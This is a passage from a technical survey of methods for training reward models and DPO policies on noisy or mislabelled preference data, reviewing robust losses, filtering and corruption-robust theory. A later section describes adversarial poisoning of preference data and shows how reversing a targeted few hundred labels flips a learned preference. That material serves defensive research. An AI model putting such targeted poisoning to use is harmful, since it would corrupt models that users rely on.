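A symmetric loss, however, captures which response wins but not by how much. Liang and colleagues show that the sigmoid loss is smallest when the predicted win rate is 1 for every response that truly wins more than half the time, so it treats a 51% favourite like a 99% favourite. Nishimori and colleagues, who use such losses in place of DPO's, argue that a correct ranking is enough. They prove that a policy trained on a correctly ranked reward has a higher expected true reward than the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than a bound on the suboptimality gap, since any improvement satisfies it. Their proof also assumes unlimited data and a positive chance of comparing every pair of responses, which rules out cases like A and B above.

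The result also covers the order-dependent flip rates described earlier, because randomly swapping the two responses merges those rates into one. Swapping reverses the sign of both the label and the reward difference, so their product, and hence the loss, stays the same and the swaps don't actually need to be made.

If an interface shuffles the responses before the annotator sees them, a habit of clicking on the left-hand one hurts both responses equally, so the noise is symmetric. Shuffling the responses only after annotation doesn't remove a bias towards one source, and that bias can be large enough that training with a symmetric loss ranks the wrong response first. Suppose GPT-4's reply to some prompt should win 40% of comparisons, but the annotator wrongly picks it in half of those it should lose. It then wins 70%, and a model trained with a symmetric loss will rank it first.

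Nishimori and colleagues tested the losses on pairs of handwritten digits, using each digit's value as its reward and drawing the labels from a Bradley-Terry model. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 100 passes through the data and measured how often the model recognised the larger digit. Without flips, the logistic loss scored 89.8% and the ramp loss 92.2%. At ε = 0.3 the scores were 66.2% and 82.2%, and at 0.4 they were 58.3% and 70.8%. The unhinged loss did worse than the other symmetric losses throughout, scoring 77.7% without flips.

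The differences were much smaller with language models. Llama-3.2-3B was trained on 20,000 pairs for one epoch, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference answers.

| Win rate, % | Anthropic data, no added flips | Anthropic data, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO with the true rate | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
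| Sigmoid loss | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss leads DPO by 3.0 points without added noise and by 5.2 points at 40% added noise, so more than half of its advantage may be unrelated to the added flips. The rDPO results need some caution because the paper's appendix prints that loss with the wrong sign on its second term. The printed formula adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, which makes it a rescaled cDPO. The same appendix swaps the two weights in cDPO, so the printed loss would train on fully reversed labels at ε = 0. Since cDPO scored 84.3% there, the code evidently did not follow the printed formula, and the rDPO error may be a misprint too.

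### ROPO

The ROPO method of Liang and colleagues combines a partly symmetric loss with an attempt to find and discard the flipped pairs. It repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy on a weighted sum of the logistic and sigmoid losses, with the sigmoid part 14 times as heavy in the main experiments.
2. Discard the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.
3. For each discarded prompt, let the model write three new responses and pair each with both of the originals, labelling the original as the winner. Of these six candidates, add the one with the lowest loss to the data.

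The mixed loss gives the most weight to pairs on which the policy is undecided. The table below compares its pulls with those of the other losses, using ε = 0.3 for the two that need a rate. Only the proportions within a row matter, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

| Loss | Label firmly confirmed (z = 3) | Undecided (z = 0) | Label firmly contradicted (z = −3) |
|---|---|---|---|
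| DPO | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| cDPO | −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| rDPO | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.70 |
| Sigmoid | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ROPO | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

The filter works only if flipped pairs have higher losses than clean ones midway through training. Liang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss makes this difficult. With 30% flips and pairs whose better response wins 60% of the time, the DPO loss requires the half-trained policy's win probabilities to be within 4 percentage points of their final values, while the sigmoid loss allows a gap of 50 points. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, flipped pairs made up about 34% of the pairs with the highest DPO loss and 60% of those with the highest ROPO loss, so even the ROPO filter threw out two clean pairs for every three flipped ones.

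When each pair has only one label, no filter can always tell a flip from an honest vote for the worse response, because the two look exactly alike. Luo and colleagues calculate that even a learner who knows the true rewards and considers a flip as likely as not has an error rate of at least 27% when the reward gap is 1 and 5% when it is 3.

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 0, 20% and 40% of labels flipped, and GPT-4 judged the outputs. On the Reddit summaries, Mistral's win rate with DPO fell from 63.0% without added flips to 49.6% with 40%. With rDPO and a tuned rate it fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, and with ROPO only from 79.0% to 75.8%. Liang and colleagues believe the existing data were already quite noisy, but ROPO also trains in several rounds and generates new pairs, so its 16-point lead over DPO without added flips is hard to attribute to robustness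 alone.

In ROPO's own breakdown for Mistral on UltraFeedback, most of the gain came from changing the loss. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 82.7% of comparisons. Changing the loss raised this to 86.3%, filtering then raised it to 88.1%, and adding new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7%. The paper calls filtering the most effective part, but the loss contributed more here and is also the easiest part to adopt. ROPO has held up reasonably well since. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swapped 5% to 30% of labels when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found ROPO the closest competitor to its own method.

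### How much noise ordinary training tolerates

Flips at 40% ruined the digit classifier but reduced DPO's performance with Llama-3.2-3B by only about five points. Training length probably explains much of the difference, since the classifier had 100 passes in which to memorise wrong labels and the language model had one. The Reddit experiment supports this explanation, because DPO's win rate on Mistral with 20% flips fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three.

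Short training helps because all margins start at zero, where the logistic loss is almost exactly the straight line log 2 − z/2, which is a symmetric loss. Early in training, every label therefore has about the same weight, so random flips slow the policy's training without changing the average direction of its updates. Labels that the policy contradicts gain their extra weight only later.

Im and Li analyse this early phase for DPO and related losses, stopping while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. In their model the prompts fall into two groups that call for opposite one-token answers, and the network's internal representations of each group cluster around a direction on a sphere. They ask how often the trained model ranks a new pair wrongly. If the two clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error rate stays near zero for all flip rates up to

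1/2 − O(((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N)),

where N is the number of training pairs and γ measures how tight the clusters are. Closer to 1/2, the error rate climbs in a nearly straight line towards 50%. The data needed to withstand a given ε grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The dependence on ε is the same as for rDPO, and no correction of the loss can remove it, because each label simply carries less information.

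They tested the prediction in simulations with 200 to 2,000 points in 512 dimensions and 100 runs per setting. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates when the clusters were tighter and when there was more data. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that do or do not express a certain behaviour, raising the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the average representations of the two groups were 18.3 apart, and accuracy held up even at high flip rates. For "desire to remove safety precautions", the distance was 5.1, and accuracy began to decline steadily at a much lower flip rate. For this second behaviour, the distance was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model, and robustness across the three models increased with distance.

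Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and using a noise-robust method when it is small. This is easy to do, but the tasks they studied are far simpler than writing a good answer. In a one-token choice between two well-separated groups, thousands of labels help determine a single direction, whereas in open-ended dialogue many features of a response may each depend on only a few labels.

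## What if some comparisons are more likely to be mislabelled than others?

The corrections for random flips assume that annotators misjudge easy and hard comparisons equally often. This assumption simplifies the algebra but describes people poorly. Anyone can see that a reply about a refund is rude, but noticing that a polite reply is wrong may require reading three pages of terms and conditions. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, consider it reasonable to expect more errors on intrinsically harder examples. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, add other sources of error, including tired or inattentive annotators and model judges that favour long answers even when these are factually wrong.

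Nobody knows how common such errors are. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels which conflict with a trained model's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of Anthropic's dialogue data and 48% of SHP. But Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, used a different method and flagged only 1.2% of the Anthropic pairs. Cleanlab seems to have scored the Anthropic responses one at a time, since it counted 321,600 items, roughly twice the number of pairs, and a response that lost to an excellent rival may look good on its own. Still, a thirtyfold difference on one dataset suggests that the two methods measure different things.

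### Chance, mistakes and taste

A surprising label has several possible explanations. The annotator may slightly prefer A but happen to pick B, which is the randomness that Bradley-Terry already assumes. He may also have misread one of the replies, or belong to a group that prefers B.

Menon and colleagues use "noise" only for errors added to the inherent uncertainty, but some experiments use it more broadly. Bukharin and colleagues, for example, create "stochastic noise" by drawing labels with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry model, so the labels contain no added errors. At τ = 2 the labels are indistinguishable from clean labels generated with every reward halved.

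Asking annotators the same question twice can show whether they disagree because of taste or chance. In the earlier example, annotators with opposite tastes together chose A 68% of the time. Each picks their favourite four times in five, so two answers from the same person agree 68% of the time. If everyone had the same 68% chance of choosing A, the two answers would agree only 56% of the time. But ordinary randomness and careless clicking both give 56%, so repetition can't distinguish between them. Telling taste from mistakes matters because only mistakes need correcting. When tastes differ, someone has to decide whom to serve, and optimisation over annotator groups makes that decision explicit.

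### Different rewards, the same labels

Let ρ(x) be the flip rate for pair x, p the true win rate and q the win rate in the labels. Solving the earlier formula for the flip rate gives

ρ(x) = (p − q)/(2p − 1).

If ρ(x) can take any value, a learner can explain the same labels with very different rewards. Suppose there are three responses and unlimited labels on every comparison:

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Flips needed if rewards are A = 2, B = 1, C = 0 | Flips needed if A = 5, B = 2, C = 0 | Flips needed if A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 |
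|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73% | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| B against C | 73% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| A against C | 88% | 0% | 11% | 100% |

All three explanations fit perfectly, but they lead to different policies. With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each response equal probability, RLHF would produce A 67% of the time under the first set of rewards, 95% under the second and 9% under the third.

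Requiring ρ(x) < 1/2 rules out the reversed rewards, because the majority winner of each pair is then the true winner. But the first two explanations remain possible, because the observed gap is only a lower limit on the true gap.

Correcting every label with the same flip rate makes the learned preference less accurate for some pairs. Suppose the better response would win 80% of the time without label noise in each of two comparisons, one easy to judge and one hard. Their flip rates average 0.2, and the learner uses that average in the rDPO loss.

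| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Win rate in the labels | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| True reward gap | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Gap fitted by DPO | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| Gap fitted by rDPO with ε = 0.2 | 2.94 | 0.62 |

Plain DPO's gap for the easy pair was already nearly correct, and the correction more than doubles it. For the hard pair, the correction recovers less than half of the gap.

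Uneven noise can also reverse the ranking of two responses that nobody compared directly. Suppose A beats C 95% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, and labels are flipped at a rate of 0.35 for the first pair and 0.05 for the second. A then wins 63.5% of its labelled comparisons and B wins 77%, so the fitted reward ranks B above A, even though the majority label is correct for both pairs.

### What survives when the flip rate varies

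The classical result of Menon and colleagues covers noise whose rate depends on the example, stays below 1/2, and is the same whichever label is true. If a classifier does nearly as well as possible on the noisy labels, it also does nearly as well as possible on the clean ones. More exactly, its excess error on clean labels is at most

1/(1 − 2ρ_max)

times its excess error on noisy labels, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate. The factor is 3.3 for ρ_max = 0.35 and 10 for 0.45. The learner doesn't need to know any of the rates.

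The reason is easiest to see with a symmetric loss. Flips again multiply the expected loss on a pair by a positive number and add a constant, but the multiplier, 1 − 2ρ(x), now varies from pair to pair, so the noise changes how much weight each pair gets. If a function's output can be set separately for every pair, these weights don't change the best output, which is why the theorem needs a sufficiently rich class of functions. A reward model is more constrained because it gives each response one number, so its predictions for A against C and B against C fix its prediction for A against B. If it cannot fit every pair, the weights affect which ones it gets wrong. The theorem also measures errors only on the kinds of pairs in the data, so it gives no guarantee for A against B in the example above.

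Label noise leaves only the win-rate threshold of 1/2 unchanged. Menon and colleagues show that a clean win rate exceeds t exactly when the noisy one exceeds t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t), where ρ(x) is the flip rate for comparison x. For t = 0.8, the noisy threshold is 0.77 at a flip rate of 0.05 and 0.59 at 0.35. A developer who wants to keep only strong preferences would therefore have to know ρ(x).

The order of the win rates also stays the same if we further assume, roughly, that flips are most common when the true win rate is near 1/2 and become rarer as the winner becomes clearer. If the flip rate depends only on the reward gap, the noisy win rate still increases with the gap, though the curve is no longer logistic. Menon and colleagues learn this curve along with the weights, using an existing algorithm, Isotron. They tested it on handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping more labels near the boundary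 between the two digits. With 16% of labels flipped, Isotron was about as accurate as ordinary linear regression, at nearly 99%. With 39% flipped, Isotron scored 87.7% and linear regression 82.6%.

A judge who favours long answers breaks these conditions because his mistakes go in one direction. Like the annotator in Nishimori and colleagues' example who always favours GPT-4, he can make the worse response the majority winner even if no flip rate exceeds 1/2.

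### R³M: an offset for each pair

Since the data cannot determine an arbitrary ρ(x), any method has to add an assumption. Bukharin and colleagues assume that errors are sparse. Their method, R³M, gives every pair i an offset δ_i, most of which should be zero, and models the recorded label as having probability σ(z_i + δ_i), where z_i is the margin. A large offset explains a surprising label without changing the reward. To stop offsets from explaining everything, training minimises

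−log σ(z_i + δ_i) + λ|δ_i|, with λ between 0 and 1.

Each training step has two parts:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and find the best offset, which is δ_i = max{log(1/λ − 1) − z_i, 0}.
2. Hold the offset fixed and update the reward model by gradient descent.

The formula for the offset takes almost no time to compute, and the same procedure works for DPO. When the margin z_i is below log(1/λ − 1), the offset raises z_i + δ_i to that value, and the pair's pull on the model becomes λ. Otherwise the pull is σ(−z_i), as in DPO. R³M is therefore DPO with each label's pull capped at λ. With λ = 0.5, a label with z_i = −3, which is strongly at odds with the model's ranking, has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.95.

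The cap helps with uneven noise but can't identify which labels are wrong. For the two comparisons in the table above, R³M with λ = 0.5 fits gaps of 1.74 and 0.63, closer to the truth overall than rDPO. On clean labels with an 80% win rate, however, it fits a gap of 1.95 instead of 1.39, because it discounts the genuine votes for the worse response as if some of them were errors.

The theoretical guarantee gives less support to R³M than it appears to. For a finite set of prompts and responses with bounded rewards and offsets, Bukharin and colleagues bound the squared error of the estimated reward by a constant times

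(s + |S||A|)/n,

where s is the number of corrupted pairs, |S||A| the number of prompt-response combinations and n the number of pairs. If s is no larger than |S||A|, the error shrinks as fast as with clean data. If s is a fixed share of n, it need not shrink to zero. But the theorem sets the penalty in the averaged loss to 1/n, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula for a single pair. At that value every fitted offset is zero and R³M is ordinary maximum likelihood. The bound therefore shows that a few bad labels do limited damage to ordinary training, and it gives no evidence that the offsets improve on it.

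The experimental evidence is more favourable. Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B without adding any noise, and Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers to 800 prompts with those of the instruction-tuned model. R³M raised DPO's win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on Anthropic's dialogue data and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. It gave positive offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude agreed with those labels less often than with the rest. But with 800 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of almost two percentage points. On dialogue, DPO with dropout, a general guard against overfitting, reached 61.9%, so some of the gain may not come from handling mislabelled pairs.

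### Optimal transport: trusting the neighbours

Pan and colleagues assume instead that similar responses deserve similar scores. Their method, SelectiveRM, trains on individual responses labelled good or bad rather than on preference pairs. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here the method matches recorded labels to the model's predictions, as follows:

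1. Turn each prompt and response into a vector z_i with a frozen language model.
2. Predict a score r̂_j for every response.
3. Set the cost of matching label r_i to prediction r̂_j at ‖z_i − z_j‖² + ℓ(r_i, r̂_j). A match is cheap if the responses are similar and the label fits the prediction.
4. Find the cheapest plan that matches only a share κ of the total, with no label or prediction used more than once in all.
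5. Update the model on the matched labels only.

Suppose ten similar polite replies all have high predicted scores, but one of them is labelled "bad". That label is far from all ten predictions, so the transport plan leaves it out when κ = 0.9. Full transport, with κ = 1, would have to match the label to a prediction, and the model would train on it.

Leaving out labels that contradict their neighbours works if mistakes are scattered. If a judge consistently rewards long answers, the neighbouring labels contain the same mistake, and the label that contradicts them may be the correct one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise resembling a systematic pattern could violate their assumption. The method would also leave out the labels of an honest annotator with unusual taste.

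They prove an upper bound on the error against true labels, but only for the responses that the plan keeps, which they argue informally contain much less noise. The proof also requires a bounded loss that satisfies the triangle inequality, but the cross-entropy loss in their experiments is unbounded and doesn't satisfy that inequality.

They compared SelectiveRM with ordinary training and 15 other methods for noisy labels. The mean squared errors on unaltered test labels were:

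| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best competitor | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Full transport | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| Partial transport, ignoring similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from discarding labels, and similarity adds a little more. The paper presents its method as an answer to instance-dependent noise, but its appendix gives constant rates for the added label flips, 20% in both directions for the main results. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case that motivated the method. The three datasets used were also the ones for which Cleanlab estimated little existing noise. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimated noise rate, which would discard 39% of the Anthropic data.

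### Experiments with structured errors

In experiments that compare kinds of noise, structured errors are often surprisingly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, where labels run from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). The model learns thresholds that divide reward gaps into these seven levels. They either moved labels by one level or replaced them with random ones, then measured accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better response.

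| Share of labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down one level with equal probability, so the errors largely cancel. This does not fit their description of the moves as "systematic" and as a model of annotators with consistently wrong thresholds. A one-level move also cannot reverse a preference, since +1 becomes 0 or +2. Random replacement picks the opposite side three times in seven, so altering half the labels reverses about 21% of preferences. The table mainly shows that errors about the strength of a preference do much less harm than errors about its direction.

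Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, studied labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. Their variant of DPO trains the stronger preference's margin to exceed the weaker one's. They corrupted only these labels, not the ordinary preferences. With Llama-3.2-3B, win rates against ordinary DPO fell as the share of labels flipped uniformly at random rose from 10% to 30% to 50%. They then made flips more likely when the two preferences were similar in strength, keeping a correct label with probability σ((m_s − m_w)/τ), where m_s and m_w are the stronger and weaker margins. As τ rose from 1 to 16, the win rate of the version trained on randomly matched preferences rose from 56% to 59%, and its accuracy from 67.2% to 69.5%.

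Errors on near-ties should do less harm, but this result is almost implausibly good. If the margins are differences between UltraFeedback scores, which run from 1 to 10, no margin can exceed 9. At τ = 16, even a pair with that margin would have its label flipped 36% of the time, and most labels would be close to random. Uniform flips at 50% reduced the win rate, so it is odd that these flips slightly raised it. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the noise acts as regularisation. The comparison would have been more informative if they had matched the two kinds of noise by the number of labels flipped.

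Bukharin and colleagues tested more damaging errors on simulated robots, using labels based on the simulator's true reward. In one test, they reversed the labels on the comparisons with the largest reward gaps, where a mistake should be least likely. The scores below are returns relative to training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs. The shares in the last two rows are calculated from the batch size implied by their figure of 6.25%.

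| Labels | HalfCheetah, ordinary | HalfCheetah, R³M | Ant, ordinary | Ant, R³M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, temperature 3 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Clearest 6.25% reversed | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Clearest 12.5% reversed | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Clearest 25% reversed | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

R³M usually does slightly better than ordinary training, but neither works well once a quarter of the labels are wrong in this way. In another test, the simulated annotator judged each movement mostly by its last moments, so the labels consistently followed the wrong rule. With the strongest version of this bias, ordinary training reached 0.69 on HalfCheetah and R³M reached 0.79. Collecting more labels from the same annotator would teach the robot this wrong rule more precisely.

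## What can be guaranteed when an adversary chooses which data to corrupt?

The simulated annotator that judged movements by their last moments taught the robot a wrong rule by accident. An adversary can teach a model a wrong rule with far fewer labels by changing the ones that do the most damage.

Researchers have studied such attacks since at least 2023. Yang and colleagues cite eight papers on poisoning preference data, including *Best-of-Venom*, which injects poisoned pairs, and *PoisonBench*, which assesses how vulnerable language models are. A successful attack could make a model's outputs biased, toxic or harmful. Yang and colleagues flip 30% of the labels in their main experiments, but they describe this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

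An adversary who chooses which labels to reverse can flip a learned preference by corrupting a small share of the data. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 preference pairs determine how its assistant weighs one feature, such as promising a refund, and honest labels favour the better reply in 730 of them. Reversing 500 labels at random, or 0.5% of the file, would hit about five of these pairs and lower the fitted reward gap between the better and worse replies from 0.99 to 0.98. If the adversary instead reverses 500 of the 730 labels that favour the better reply, only 230 still do, and the fitted gap becomes −1.21, so the assistant learns to prefer the worse reply.

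### Why more data does not remove the error

With random flips at a known rate, enough labels reveal the true win rate. An adversary can prevent this at any sample size, as a comparison of two imaginary worlds shows. In the first world A truly beats B 45% of the time, and in the second 55%. The adversary may change 5% of the labels. In the first world he changes five labels in every hundred from B to A, and in the second he changes five from A to B. The learner finds A winning half the labels in both worlds and cannot tell them apart. The same trick works for any two win rates 2α apart. (Clean shares vary a little by chance, so the rates must be very slightly closer together for the adversary to stay within his budget.)

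The two files look the same, so any training method must treat them the same way. Under Bradley-Terry, a 55% win rate means a reward gap of 0.20, in favor of B in the first world and A in the second. A policy that gives A with probability a loses 0.20a in the first world and 0.20(1 − a) in the second, so the larger loss is at least 0.10. For small α, this lower bound is about 2α. If 5% of the labels had been flipped at random instead, A would have won 45.5% of comparisons in the first world and 54.5% in the second, a difference that a thousand labels can detect.

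An adversary can do more damage by concentrating his changes on one comparison. If a share c of the pairs bears on that comparison and he can corrupt a share α of the whole dataset, he can change a share α/c of the relevant pairs. Two win rates as far as 2α/c apart can then become indistinguishable. With α = 1% and c = 10%, that gap is 20 points. If c falls to 2%, even win rates of 0 and 100% can't be told apart. At best, the error shrinks with more data until it reaches a floor that depends on both α and c.

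### Fitting the reward to the most plausible pairs

Mandal and colleagues gave the first guarantees of this kind for offline RLHF. Their theory covers behaviour over H steps, with rewards and transitions that are linear in known features. A single reply to a prompt corresponds to H = 1. The learner has to know α, or at least an upper limit on it. The method has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves, one for learning the reward and one for learning the policy.
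2. Fit the reward to the share 1 − α of the first half that it can explain best.
3. Collect all the rewards that explain the labels nearly as well.
4. Choose the policy whose worst reward in this collection is highest.

The second step is trimmed maximum likelihood. It looks for the weights θ and the subset S of (1 − α)N pairs that together maximise

Σ_{i∈S} log P_θ(label i | pair i).

Searching all subsets is computationally infeasible, so Mandal and colleagues alternate between two easier steps. They keep the pairs whose labels are most probable under the current θ, then refit θ to those pairs by logistic regression with a limit on the size of the weights. Neither step can lower the likelihood of the kept pairs, and the procedure stops when the improvement becomes negligible, though the solution may be only a local optimum. The weights start at zero, which gives every label probability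 1/2, so the first subset is arbitrary.

In the earlier comparison, A won 68 of 100 labels. With α = 0.2, trimming discards the 20 labels the model finds least probable. Once the model favours A, these all come from the 32 votes for B, so the fitted win rate becomes 68/80 = 85%. That is exactly right if someone changed 17 votes from A to B. If nobody tampered with the data, the true rate is 68%, and trimming has raised the reward gap from 0.75 to 1.73 by discarding genuine votes for B. When A has between 40 and 60 of the 100 votes, the procedure can settle on either response as the winner, depending on where it starts.

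Trimming also leaves in corrupted labels that are plausible under the fitted model, but the guarantee doesn't depend on removing them all. Suppose the average squared feature difference along every direction in feature space is at least ξ. If the estimate is a distance Δ from the truth, the clean pairs pull it back with a strength of roughly ξΔ. The corrupted pairs still in the subset push it away with a strength of at most about α, because they are few and their features have limited length. The two balance when Δ is about α/ξ. When only the labels are corrupted, this argument works without trimming, which is why Zhou and colleagues could reach an error of the same order with a much simpler method.

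### Allowing for what the attack may have hidden

If some directions have little or no coverage, the trimmed estimate may be far from the truth. Mandal and colleagues can still show that the true weights explain the labels almost as well as the estimate does. The average log-likelihoods of the two differ by at most

6αH√d + c · (d/N) · log(HN/δ),

where d is the number of features per step, δ the permitted chance of failure and c a constant. The third step therefore keeps every θ within this distance of the estimate's likelihood. More data shrink the second term, but the first stays.

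The first term is large for realistic numbers of features. With H = 1, α = 1% and 134 features, it reaches 0.695. A reward that is zero for every response treats all responses as equally good, so it predicts each label with probability 1/2 and has an average log-likelihood of −0.693. No reward can have an average above 0, so the zero reward is always within 0.695 of the best one and the collection always includes it. The constant 6 is probably loose, but the formal guarantee as stated can exclude very little.

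The last step applies the pessimism described earlier by choosing the policy with the best worst-case advantage over a fixed reference policy. The method uses a reference because comparisons give information only about differences in reward. For linear rewards, it can find this policy by searching the collection for the reward under which the best policy's advantage is smallest. It moves through the collection in small steps, and at each step it calls a separate corruption-robust reinforcement learning routine to find a good policy for the current reward.

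### The price of weak coverage

The three guarantees differ mainly in their assumptions about coverage. The figures below omit constants and apply when there are enough pairs for the floor to dominate.

| What the data must cover | The floor grows like | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every direction in feature space | α, times a slowly growing factor | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| The comparison policy's directions | α^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
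| The same directions, plus a second coverage condition | √α | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The first rate is nearly the best possible, because the floor must grow at least in proportion to α, even when the learner sees rewards directly. The slowly growing factor is exp(√log(1/(2δα))), which is about 14 for α = 1% and δ = 5%.

Uniform coverage is a demanding assumption, however. The theorem requires ξ to be at least 5α. With H = 1 and feature vectors no longer than 1, the squared length of a feature difference is at most 4. This is divided among d directions, so ξ cannot exceed 4/d. If the contractor changes 500 of 100,000 pairs, the condition can hold only with 160 features or fewer. For a model whose last layer has 4,096 features, it can hold with at most about 20 changed pairs.

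The weaker assumption limits the relative condition number. This number is based on the ratio of two averages: the squared feature difference between the policy one wants to match and the reference policy, and the squared feature difference in the data. The ratio must be finite in every direction. The data then need not cover directions that do not matter for that policy, but the attacker can exploit directions that are thinly covered.

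Suppose only 4% of pairs carry information about a weight that is either +1 or −1. Honest labels on those pairs split 73 to 27, in a direction that depends on the weight's sign. An adversary with α = 1% can change a quarter of these pairs, enough to make the split 50 to 50 in both cases. Now suppose the policy we want to match uses this feature by 0.2 in every reply. Its average squared difference is 0.04, the same as in the data, so the relative condition number is 1 and coverage looks perfect. But the learner cannot tell whether using the feature gains or loses 0.2, so in one of the two cases it must lose at least 0.1, which is √α, or ten times α. With this kind of coverage, no learner can guarantee an error below order √α.

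The further rise to α^(1/4) comes from the algorithm, which searches the collection of rewards using the slope of the best achievable value with respect to the reward weights. The reinforcement learning routine that Mandal and colleagues borrow returns only a policy and an estimate of its value, with an error f of order √α, so they estimate the slope from the difference between values at nearby rewards. If the rewards are a distance h apart, the error in the values contributes f/h to the error in the slope. A larger h reduces this contribution but adds an error of order h, because the slope changes between the two rewards. Setting h = √f balances the two errors and leaves a total of order √f, or α^(1/4).

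The third guarantee uses a new routine that also returns the average features of its policy. With a linear reward, the value is the inner product of the weights and these average features, so the average features are the slope of the value with respect to the weights. This removes the need for differencing, and the error stays at order √α. The number of calls to the routine also falls from order d⁵/α³ to order 1/α. With 10 features and α = 1%, d⁵/α³ is 100 billion. However, the second coverage condition penalises thinly covered directions more heavily. Neither condition implies the other.

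### A gap in the proof and its repair

Zhou and colleagues found an error in the proof of the uniform coverage result. The strength with which clean pairs pull the estimate back depends on the curvature of the logistic loss, which is σ(u)σ(−u) at margin u. The curvature is 1/4 at u = 0 and falls quickly as the model becomes confident, to 0.007 at u = 5. The 2024 proof used 1/4 as the smallest possible curvature when it is the largest. Confident comparisons hold the estimate in place much less firmly than the proof assumed. Zhou and colleagues point out that the corrected bound needs an extra factor of

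1/γ = 2 + e^B + e^(−B),

where B is the largest margin that the model allows. With B = 5, this factor is about 150.

In their July 2026 revision, Mandal and colleagues replace the faulty step and multiply the bound by e^(2L), where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. This corrects the direction of the inequality, and the error still grows almost in proportion to α. But the new step assumes that the margin ⟨θ, x⟩ never exceeds L, while the algorithm allows weights of length up to √(Hd). With H = 1, L = 1 and d = 100 features, margins could reach 10. The revised factor is then about 7, but it would need to be about 22,000 to cover margins of that size. The repair seems complete only if the weights have length at most 1, or if the exponent grows with the maximum length allowed for the weights.

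The revision also handles rewritten features more carefully. The original argument required corrupted feature vectors to have norms no larger than those of clean ones. The new argument instead requires extreme values to be rare among the clean features, and it rescales all features using a covariance estimate that is robust to corruption. That estimate needs a large number of pairs, which grows like a power of d^log(1/α).

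### Limiting what a label can cost

One difficulty is that the logistic loss has no upper limit. A label that contradicts a margin of 10 has a loss of about 10, so corrupting 1% of the labels can change a policy's average loss by about 0.1. The term 6αH√d arises in the same way, because the corrupted labels might have the largest loss possible under the permitted weights.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, replace the logistic loss with the squared difference between the predicted win probability and the label. Forecasters know this as the Brier score. It lies between 0 and 1, so corrupting 1% of the labels changes the average loss by at most 0.01, whatever the margins. For a response with a true win rate p, the expected score is

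p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s²,

where s is the prediction, and it is smallest at s = p. The squared loss can therefore learn by how much one response is better, which the sigmoid loss discussed earlier cannot.

The change also affects which labels steer training. The pull of a label on the margin is 2σ(z)σ(−z)² under the squared loss:

| Margin z | Pull under the logistic loss | Pull under the squared loss |
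|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

A label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect on training. This limits the harm if the label is corrupt, but it also means that a correct label does little to fix the model's error.

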